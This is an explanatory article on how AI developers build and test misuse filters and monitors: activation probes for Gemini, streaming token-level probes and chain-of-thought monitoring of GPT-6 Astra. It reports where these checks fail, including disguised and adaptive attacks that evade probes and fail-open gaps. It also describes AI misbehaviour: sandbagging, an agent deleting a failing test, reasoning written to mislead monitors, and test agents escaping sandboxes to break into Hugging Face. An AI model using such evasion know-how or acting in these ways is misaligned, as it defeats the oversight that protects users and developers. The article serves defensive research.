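Grouping works because an account seldom collects many false flags by chance. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, only about one in 7,000 accounts with 50 harmless conversations will collect five or more. In practice, however, false flags are not independent. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and whatever triggers the first flag is likely to trigger the next.

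## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini: screening long prompts for cyber misuse

Anthropic's classifiers follow a conversation while Claude is answering and can stop the answer partway. Google DeepMind studied a filter that acts earlier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt and score the prompt for cyber misuse before the model starts to answer.

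Kramár and colleagues studied probes only on prompts and left probes on answers to future work. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper doesn't disclose the thresholds those probes use or how much traffic they flag, so the evidence on how well they work comes from test sets.

### Attackers, defenders and programmers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that AI that helps people find and patch software flaws could also help others exploit them. Ordinary programming prompts also resemble attackers' prompts, and are far more common.

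Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their filters on two sorts of harmless prompt. One was ordinary traffic, mostly coding requests, on which a filter should almost never act. The other was "hard negatives", their term for harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as explaining how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or checking a program for weaknesses.

The attacks included short requests written or chosen by security experts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, requests altered with known jailbreaks, and very long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for the code of several software projects. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks combined harmful requests with similar amounts of ordinary code.

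### Why an average misses a short passage

A probe gives every token a score, and something has to combine those scores into one score for the prompt. Researchers call this step pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean. For a prompt of $n$ tokens whose activations at one layer are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean probe computes

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $w$ is the direction that the probe has learned. Kramár and colleagues took the activations from a single layer halfway through the model, whereas Cunningham and colleagues read every layer of Claude.

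Suppose a filter flags any prompt whose mean token score is above 0, and a prompt contains ten harmful tokens that score 10 each, while every other token scores −1. If the prompt is 50 tokens long, the mean is 1.2 and the filter flags it. At 1,000 tokens the mean is −0.89, and the filter misses it. At a million tokens the mean is about −0.9999, too close to the −1 of a harmless prompt for any practical threshold to separate them.

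An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, so that the tokens that matter count for more. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which turns $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. It then uses two learned vectors, $q$ to decide how much weight a token gets and $v$ to decide how harmful it looks:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

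The full probe adds up several of these weighted averages, or heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$.

If $q \cdot y_j$ is 6 points higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, each harmful token gets about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in a 1,000-token prompt, where the ten harmful tokens hold 80% of the total weight. In a million-token prompt they hold only 0.4%, because there are 999,990 other tokens. The lead would have to be about 11.5 points for the ten tokens to hold half the weight, and training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn a lead that large.

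The formula for updating the probe as it reads shows the same problem. After $n$ tokens, let $A_n$ be the weighted average so far and $Z_n$ the sum of all the weights. The next token changes the average to

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

The update requires storing only two numbers per head, however long the prompt is. But $Z$ can only grow, so a token late in a long prompt moves the average much less than the same token would near the start.

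### Taking the highest score instead

Kramár and colleagues' first remedy, MultiMax, drops the average. Each head $h$ reports the score of its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Adding harmless text doesn't lower the maximum, so the ten-token passage scores 10 in a prompt of any length. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million does so, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

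Their second remedy averages over a short window and then takes the highest window. For a window of $w$ tokens ending at token $t$, one head computes

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. The default window is ten tokens. Only neighbours can dilute a harmful passage now, however long the rest of the prompt is, and one odd token usually isn't enough to trigger a flag.

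The invented prompt shows the effect of each method. A score above 0 counts as a flag. In the last column, the prompt is harmless except for one stray token, which scores 5 and has the same attention weight as its neighbours.

| Pooling method | Harmful passage in 50 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In a million tokens | Stray token in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | −0.89 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
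| Attention | 9.89 | 7.83 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Rolling window | 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.40 |

If the stray token also had a high attention weight, it could dominate its window and cause a false alarm, so the window only reduces the problem.

The rolling window comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who used a 40-token window without attention weights. In their tests on high-stakes conversations, it did worse overall than the mean and came close to the best probes only on a set of medical records. This is probably because their conversations were no longer than about 4,000 tokens, so averaging lost much less than it would on long prompts. Whether a conversation is high-stakes also tends to depend on all of it, while a maximum gives too much importance to the most alarming words. Their preferred design, an attention probe, still gave such words too much importance. It rated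 a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

The right way to pool scores therefore depends on how long the text is and whether the evidence is concentrated in one place. Kramár and colleagues found the same in a side experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on tasks such as classifying news articles. The test texts resembled the training texts, and the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-window version, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979.

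### Training on short prompts, testing on others

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It contained no long prompts. Every test set differed from the training data, because Kramár and colleagues wanted to measure how well a probe performs under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. Even the ordinary short prompts came from a different Google product than the training prompts.

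A probe starts training from random numbers set by a "seed", and different seeds can lead to noticeably different error rates. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on a separate validation set. This helped less than choosing a better design. Picking the best seed instead of a typical one usually lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9.

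They ranked the filters by a weighted average of the error rates on all the test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Some weighting of this sort makes sense because attacks are rarer than ordinary prompts, but the average isn't the share of prompts that a filter gets wrong.

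The published totals don't follow those weights exactly. The separate error rates give the published totals only if each of the five sets of attacks has a weight of 2. A weight of 5 gives higher totals for every filter that misses many attacks. The table below shows the published totals, including those for three language models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as external classifiers.

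| Filter | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average probe | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
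| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

### What the window repaired

The designs differ most clearly on long attacks. The mean probe missed 99.1% of them and the attention probe missed 87.9%, although both caught most of the short attacks. The attention probe raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, but only because it rarely flagged any long prompt.

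The rolling-window attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, missed 3.0% of long attacks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe would have missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7. With so few cases, the selected probe's true miss rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%, still far below the rates of the other two.

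Designs that rely on a maximum without a window caught nearly all the long attacks but also raised many false alarms. The MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. Another version, trained with attention weights and switched to a maximum only for the test, flagged 44%. The moving-average probe, from earlier work by Anthropic, reports the highest value reached by a running average of the token scores. It flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

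Another way to repair the attention probe is to train it on long prompts. This worked about as well as the rolling window, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. With short prompts, the researchers could save the activations to disk once and reuse them for every design and seed. The extra cost matters most to a team that wants to try many designs.

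Kramár and colleagues searched for probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started with an attention probe and produced about 2,500 alternatives. The best of them also took a maximum over tokens, and its test error of 2.53% was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. This result is weaker evidence that a design can handle unseen long prompts, because scores on long prompts partly guided the search.

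### Probes against language models

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, one variant of the rolling-window probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but worse than Pro (2.21%) and Flash (2.04%). This contradicts their statement in the text that the variant outperforms all the language models. The selected probe, at 2.64%, is also worse than Pro and Flash. If missed attacks were given the stated weight of 5, Flash would still have the lowest error of the three, at about 3.1%, compared with 3.6% for the variant and 4.2% for the selected probe.

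The ranking reverses under a different weighting. Early in the project, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they later used. On that measure, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. An operator can adapt a probe to new weights by moving its threshold, whereas the prompted models return only a verdict. The early weights led to a higher threshold, which made the probe miss far more attacks, so the researchers changed the weights.

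The probe performs almost as well as a good language model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Used alone, however, it would raise many false alarms. It flagged about 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, it would catch 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so roughly one in 78 flagged prompts would be an attack. Flash would raise fewer than half as many false alarms, but it would have to read every prompt.

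False alarms were more common on harmless security work. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while Flash flagged 14.1% and 19.7%. The researchers chose to tolerate these errors by giving them a low weight.

Google has since used access rules to spare some defenders this problem. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders without its cybersecurity guardrails, and planned to offer it to developers, businesses and consumers later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both trusted access and inference-time safeguards.

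### Two thresholds and a second opinion

Kramár and colleagues reduced the errors further by sending doubtful prompts to a language model. Their cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For a prompt with probe score $s$, the decision is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

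With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt that scores −5 goes straight to Gemini, one that scores 4 is flagged, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model to be classified. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't halt one, because every decision to halt uses the second classifier's score.

The thresholds follow from a calculation on labelled prompts, sorted by probe score. It starts with the language model judging every prompt, then works out what happens if the probe takes over some of them. Letting the probe allow the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

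$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_{\text{allow}}^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LM}}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{allow}}^{(i)}$ is the weighted error from allowing prompt $i$ and $\ell_{\text{LM}}^{(i)}$ is the weighted error of the language model's verdict on it. A matching sum, $R(k)$, covers the $k$ highest-scoring prompts, which the probe would flag. As long as the two groups don't overlap, neither choice affects the other, so the designer can find the best cut-off at each end separately.

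$L(k)$ can be negative, so a cascade can make fewer errors than its language model would make alone. Suppose the 900 lowest-scoring prompts out of 1,000 are all harmless, and the language model would have flagged three of them. Letting the probe allow all 900 then avoids three errors and 900 calls to the language model.

With Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, and it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash. Sending Flash 8% of prompts at average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the deferred prompts must have cost about a quarter of the average. That is plausible because some prompts run to a million tokens and raise the average. However, an appendix puts the share of deferred prompts at about 3% for the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

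The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals for the cascade and for Flash alone overlap. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the results of many thresholds on the test data, which can make the best point look slightly better than it would on new prompts. They consider this harmless because they varied so little. Pairing the probe with Pro worked less well than pairing it with Flash at every level of spending, even though their estimate left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

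McKenzie and colleagues had already combined probes with language models in 2025, using a different rule. They ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Using one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model this way on 40% of the conversations gave the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them. Adding the probe also improved the results of models weaker than the probe, which suggests that it and these models make different mistakes. The probe didn't improve on the best result of the strongest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

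Their rule suits a test set like theirs, where half the conversations are high-stakes, because the doubtful cases then fall in the middle of the ranking. In real traffic almost every prompt is harmless, so the middle of the ranking would be full of ordinary requests. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on a prompt's score, not on the share of traffic that is harmful.

### Attacks written to get past the filter

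The selected probe missed only 2.4% of the attacks that the researchers had altered with public jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, even though the probe's training data contained no such attacks.

It did much worse against attacks disguised in new ways. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack to hide its purpose. Rewriting might have made some requests harmless, so they counted an attack only if its answer was at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A language model made this comparison.

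The selected probe missed 42.5% of these disguised attacks, or 183 of 431. Flash missed 20.7%. A probe variant that takes a maximum at test time missed 23.0%, but the researchers did not select it because its results varied much more from seed to seed. A cascade only partly protects against disguised attacks, since any that score below the lower threshold never reach the language model.

These disguises took a single attempt each. The researchers had first built a more elaborate attacker, a language model that made ten attempts at each request and learned after every one whether it had got past the filter and whether Gemini had complied. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests. To see whether the feedback helped, they calculated how often ten independent first attempts would have succeeded. If a share $p$ of first attempts at a request succeeds, the chance that at least one of $T$ attempts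 does is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

Ten fresh starts did better than ten attempts with feedback. Bayoumi and colleagues likewise found that most of an adaptive attacker's advantage came from repetition. But when Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they doubt that anyone can fully prevent such attacks. They suggest combining probes with account-level measures, which can respond to a user's repeated attempts, unlike a filter that scores each prompt separately.

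## Scoring every token inside the serving software

Kramár and colleagues' probes finish before Gemini starts to answer. Catching harm that appears only in the answer requires scoring each token as the model writes it, with software that can act on the score while the same processors generate answers for other users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Its Iris Cyber Probe monitors Reflection AI's model Beam during long sessions in which the model works as an agent, running commands as well as writing text.

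### A memory that each token updates

The probe takes one activation per token, from a single layer of Beam, and compresses its 5,120 numbers into a vector $x_t$ of 64. It then updates a memory $m_t$ of 128 numbers and computes a harm score $p_t$ from the memory. The update, called a minGRU, usually has this form:

$$g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), \qquad m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t \odot (W_m x_t + b_m), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot m_t + b)$$

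Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate $g_t$ sets how much of the old memory is replaced at each new token. Anthropic's moving average uses a fixed number for this, whereas the gate depends on the token. Suppose one entry of the memory is 2 and the value proposed for the new token is −1. With a gate of 0.1, the entry becomes 1.7, so a neutral word leaves most of the earlier suspicion in place. With a gate of 0.9, it becomes −0.7, as it should when the model starts to refuse.

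Each score takes about 690,000 operations. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds about one part in 67,000 to the computation.

### Labels for passages

A single label for a conversation records that it contains harm, but not where the harm occurs. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. The model then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each passage. When an answer was uncertain, the model tried both options and labelled the passage only if all the outcomes agreed. This produced just over a million labelled passages from automated red-teaming, real deployments and data vendors.

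The loss weights tokens as Cunningham and colleagues do, but within each passage and with a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1. A token whose logit is 0.5 below the highest in its passage gets less than 1% of the top token's weight, so training acts almost entirely on the few highest-scoring tokens.

The researchers tested the labels by training pairs of matched probes, one on passage labels and the other on a single label per conversation. They scored both with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, where chance is again 0.5. In one pair, the passage-label probe scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, and the conversation-label probe scored 0.641. The conversation-label probe was slightly better at identifying harmful conversations as a whole (0.958 against 0.947). A probe that scores well on whole conversations can therefore be a poor guide to when to stop the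 model.

### How much the probe catches, and when

The researchers chose thresholds on one set of conversations so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones, then tested it on another set. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. With the limit at 1%, it caught 65.0% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model that judged each passage in a single call, caught 72.7% at the 5% limit and 27.7% at the 1% limit.

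The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the same procedure labelled both its training data and the test data. On short, isolated requests from another test, all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tried did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

The harmless test conversations were hard to classify. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the 5% setting and 0.09%, or three sessions, at the 1% setting. Most programmers would rarely if ever trigger the filter, but security professionals would trigger it often.

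At the 5% setting, the first alarms in the 2,828 harmful conversations came at these points:

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

Some of the early alarms may be correct. The probe flagged 21% of the supposedly harmless passages in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of passages in harmless conversations. When the researchers read the flagged passages, many appeared harmful.

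An automated red-teaming agent had made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 more during it. That would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56% if a flag at any point counts as a block. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The attacking agent had no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

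### Token scores from whole-answer labels

Most developers don't have a million labelled passages. Public safety datasets usually label whole answers, so a filter that scores individual tokens has to get its training labels from another source.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, make an assumption about how harmful answers unfold. Their safeguard, also called Kelp, reads the guarded model's activations and keeps a gated memory much like the Iris probe's. Its training loss is

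$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ends}} + \lambda_1\,\text{mean}\,|\hat y_t - \hat y_{t-1}| + \lambda_2\,\text{mean}\,\max(0,\ \hat y_{t-1} - \hat y_t)$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the harm score of token $t$. The first term treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. The second term penalises every change in the score, and the third penalises falls. (The published formula for the third term has the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise rises and contradicts the description beside it.) Together they push the score to stay low, rise once and stay high.

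The loss matters because one wrongly flagged token can stop an answer. Li and colleagues measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They computed it first from the score at the last token, then by counting an answer as flagged if any of its tokens was flagged. On one dataset, the memory without the loss scored 0.843 by the first method but only 0.509 by the second. With the loss, it scored 0.846 and 0.833.

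Kelp's assumption fails when an answer is harmful from the start. *HaloGuard 2.0* observed that most harmful answers in the usual datasets are like this, and Kelp's training labels their first ten tokens as safe. This could delay Kelp's alarms, but the F1 scores wouldn't show the delay, because an alarm on the last token counts as much as one on the eleventh. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scores streaming filters the same way.

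*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates where the harm begins during training instead of fixing that point in advance. The filter is first trained on the whole-answer label. After each round, the method treats rises in the filter's own scores as evidence of where the harm began. If five tokens scored about 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the total rise is 0.8, and the share of it completed by each token is 0, 0, 0.125, 0.75 and 1. These shares gradually replace the original label as the training targets. The danger is that a filter that reacts late will be trained to keep doing so, because the loss has a further term that penalizes falling scores but none that penalizes late ones.

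Other developers train on finer labels. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor on labels for both tokens and answers. After seeing 18% of an answer on average, it reached an F1 above 0.95, close to what filters achieve on complete answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is trained on answers marked at the point where they turn unsafe. It is a separate language model that reads text. Qwen says it supports 119 languages and gives one of three verdicts: safe, controversial or unsafe. It acts only after two flagged tokens in a row, and is slightly less accurate than the version that reads complete answers.

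That loss is probably smaller than the effect of deciding what counts as harmful. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting controversial prompts as unsafe raised the F1 of the largest complete-text version of Qwen3Guard from 76.0 to 91.4 (out of 100) on one set of prompts and lowered it from 82.8 to 68.9 on another.

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) attach a probe to one middle layer of the language model to avoid running a separate guard model. The probe reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions, and they describe it as built for speed more than accuracy.

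| Filter | What it reads | Source of token scores | Added computation or delay | Evidence on early judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | One layer's activations | Labelled passages | 0.6% or 4.8% of throughput | 66% of harmful conversations flagged by the end of the first harmful passage |
| Kelp | Activations | Whole-answer labels and an assumed harmless start | 0.42 ms per token | F1 of 0.833 with any token triggering, 0.846 at the last token |
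| Shu and colleagues' probe | One layer's activations | A probe that stands in for a guard model | Under 1 ms per token | Recovers most of the guard model's decisions |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Text | Marked points where answers turn unsafe | A second language model | Slight loss against the complete-text version |

The delays aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues timed Kelp in a basic research set-up, where it lengthened a 1,024-token answer from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with up to 64 people using Beam at once, and most of the engineering problems arise under that kind of load.

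### One pass, many users

A serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users, saves time by processing several requests in one pass. Each layer of the model then produces one table of activations, with rows from different people's conversations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, one such engine. Operators supply their own trained probes.

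Suppose one pass handles three requests. Requests A and C are partway through their answers, so each contributes one row. Request B has just arrived, and the engine processes the first three tokens of its prompt, which adds three rows. Row 1 belongs to A, rows 2 to 4 to B and row 5 to C. If A then finishes, row 1 of the next pass belongs to B. A probe that still linked row 1 to A would put B's activations into A's memory, and could stop the wrong person's answer.

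Undercurrent therefore rebuilds the list at every pass from the engine's schedule. For each request, the schedule gives the number of tokens already processed and the number in this pass. These numbers are enough to work out which request each row belongs to and its position. The library also gives each request its own copy of the probe, so no two conversations share a memory.

The correct row can still contain incomplete values. Some models in vLLM save time by delaying an addition until the next layer, so the obvious place to read an activation holds only part of it. A probe applied to that partial vector would return a meaningless score without raising an error. Khatri checks for this by running the same small models in two engines and requiring their activations to match to within 0.1%.

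### Waiting for the score

An in-line probe runs as part of generation, and the engine waits for its result before continuing. A parallel probe receives a copy of the activations and processes them while the model keeps generating. In Undercurrent, only in-line probes can stop an answer.

The delay from in-line probes depends on how many activations they read per token and how long each reading takes. On a laptop running GPT-2, a small model from 2019, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. A large server takes much less time per step, and if a step took 10 milliseconds, the same delay would add 13%. Khatri has not yet measured the overhead on GPUs, the processors that large models run on.

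In vLLM, a slow in-line probe also delays every other request in the batch. A parallel probe avoids this but can fall behind the model. Khatri tested one that took about twice as long per token as the model and could queue four activations. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit, the model kept its speed but the probe missed about half the tokens. When the library instead made the model wait, the probe processed every token but throughput fell by 53%.

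A system can combine the two approaches by holding back text, as *SentGuard* does. *SentGuard* checks one stretch of about ten tokens while the model writes the next. If the model paused for every check, sixteen checks of 36 milliseconds each would add 576 milliseconds. Because the checks overlap with writing, only the last one adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds.

### When the probe fails

An operator can limit how long the engine waits for an in-line probe, and has to choose what happens if the probe times out or crashes. The filter can fail open, which lets the answer continue, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for probes that monitor quality, and failing closed where unchecked text would do more damage than a truncated answer.

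Rare failures add up when a probe checks every token. If the probe misses its time limit on one token in 100,000, failing closed (stopping the answer) will cut off about 1% of 1,000-token answers. Failing open (continuing without the score) usually adds little risk when it affects one token, since the probe will score the next token anyway, but it leaves the model unguarded if it continues throughout an outage. A sensible rule would be to continue after a single missed score and stop the answer after several in a row.

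Undercurrent's safety cut-out instead removes the time limit after five consecutive failures (the default) and goes back to waiting for as long as the probe takes. The operator's choice to fail closed then no longer applies, just when the probe is least reliable. The library logs a warning, but someone has to notice it.

Alfano and colleagues' benchmark in effect fails closed. The user's software shows a token only after receiving a valid score for it, so the text stalls if the scoring does.

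### The price of an extra GPU

With the Iris probe running on an additional GPU, Beam's throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 0.6% at 64 concurrent users. Beam itself ran on four GPUs, so the operator pays for a quarter more hardware, and throughput per GPU falls by about 20%. One scoring GPU might be able to serve several copies of Beam, but the researchers tested only one copy at a time.

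Having the probe share one of Beam's own GPUs lowered throughput by 4.8%, though about 0.8 percentage points of that came from a slightly longer measuring period. This arrangement is much more efficient per GPU. The probe does far too little arithmetic to explain the loss, so most of it presumably comes from moving activations and scheduling the work.

Users notice delay more than throughput, and the 0.6% figure measures only throughput. The median response took 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.50 seconds (11% longer) with the probe on the extra GPU, and 3.72 seconds with it on a shared GPU.

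### From the first harmful token to the halt

Suppose an answer turns harmful at its 41st token. The probe's score starts to climb there and passes the threshold at the 46th. A model computes a token's activation only when it takes that token in to write the next one, so the 46th token gets its score during the pass that produces the 47th. How much the user has seen by the time the answer stops depends on the software:

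| Set-up | Tokens seen | Harmful tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| The software holds each token until its score arrives | 45 | 5 |
| An in-line probe in a simple engine that handles one request at a time | 47 | 7 |
| An in-line probe in vLLM, which has already scheduled another pass | 48 or more | 8 or more |
| The same, with a separate process handling the verdicts | Up to 1 more | Up to 1 more |

The counts assume one token per pass. The server in Alfano and colleagues' benchmark used a small model to draft up to eight tokens, which Beam then checked together. On such a server, halting one pass late could let several tokens through.

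In this example, holding each token until it is scored keeps only a few harmful tokens from the user. The other five reached the user because the probe needed more evidence, so faster software wouldn't have stopped them. Holding the whole sentence would have stopped them if it ended after the 46th token, but the user would then receive the text in bursts.

To stop an agent from doing harm, the filter has to halt it before a harmful command runs. A command can't run until the model finishes writing it, so a halt that comes a few tokens late may still be in time. In one of Alfano and colleagues' test conversations, a user presented destroying billing records as routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request, then Beam's reasoning, before the command appeared. In the 28% of harmful conversations where the first alarm came after the first harmful passage, any command in that passage could already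 have run.

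## Monitors that read written reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

The Iris probe detects warning signs in a model's reasoning from its activations. A monitor can also read the reasoning as text. This is one of the ways OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026.

The filters described so far mostly look for users who want harmful help, while OpenAI's monitoring looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour by the model that its user and developer didn't want. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test and the agent deletes the test instead, a filter that checks only the request will miss this because the request was harmless.

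### What the reasoning adds

An action often has several possible explanations. If an agent does badly on a research task, the task may have been too hard, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The finished work can look the same in both cases, but the chain of thought may show which it was. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

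In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running on those agents, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, so this conclusion concerns a case the designers already knew about.

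### When written reasoning can be trusted

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, argued for reading models' reasoning. It recommended investing in this alongside other methods, and warned that developers could easily lose the ability to do it through choices made for unrelated reasons.

First, the model must need to write its reasoning out. One pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so on a long problem the model writes down intermediate results and uses them in later passes. A monitor can read those results. If the model can solve the problem without writing them down, the chain of thought may be short or empty.

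Second, the text must reflect what determines the model's behaviour. A model might choose an answer because of a hint in the prompt and then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint. A monitor would find nothing wrong with the argument.

Researchers can't measure either condition directly, so they use proxies. For the first, they make the model answer immediately and see how hard a problem it can still solve. For the second, they measure controllability, the share of cases in which the reasoning follows an instruction about its form, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, found controllability between 0.1% and 15.4%, and considered these low scores good news.

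Training can weaken the second condition. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to write such reasoning without behaving any better. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI tries not to grade the chain of thought during this training, but it accidentally graded it for several models before GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it expects enough such grading would cause one.

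Other training can help monitors. Earlier work had found that reasoning becomes more informative in the early stages of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this effect depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity, so developers can't count on it.

### What OpenAI monitors, and what it costs

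Since Astra's launch, OpenAI has monitored all external use of the model that involves tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Tools, such as a web browser or a command line, let the model act outside the conversation. The overview describes the computing power this monitoring requires as significant but gives no figure.

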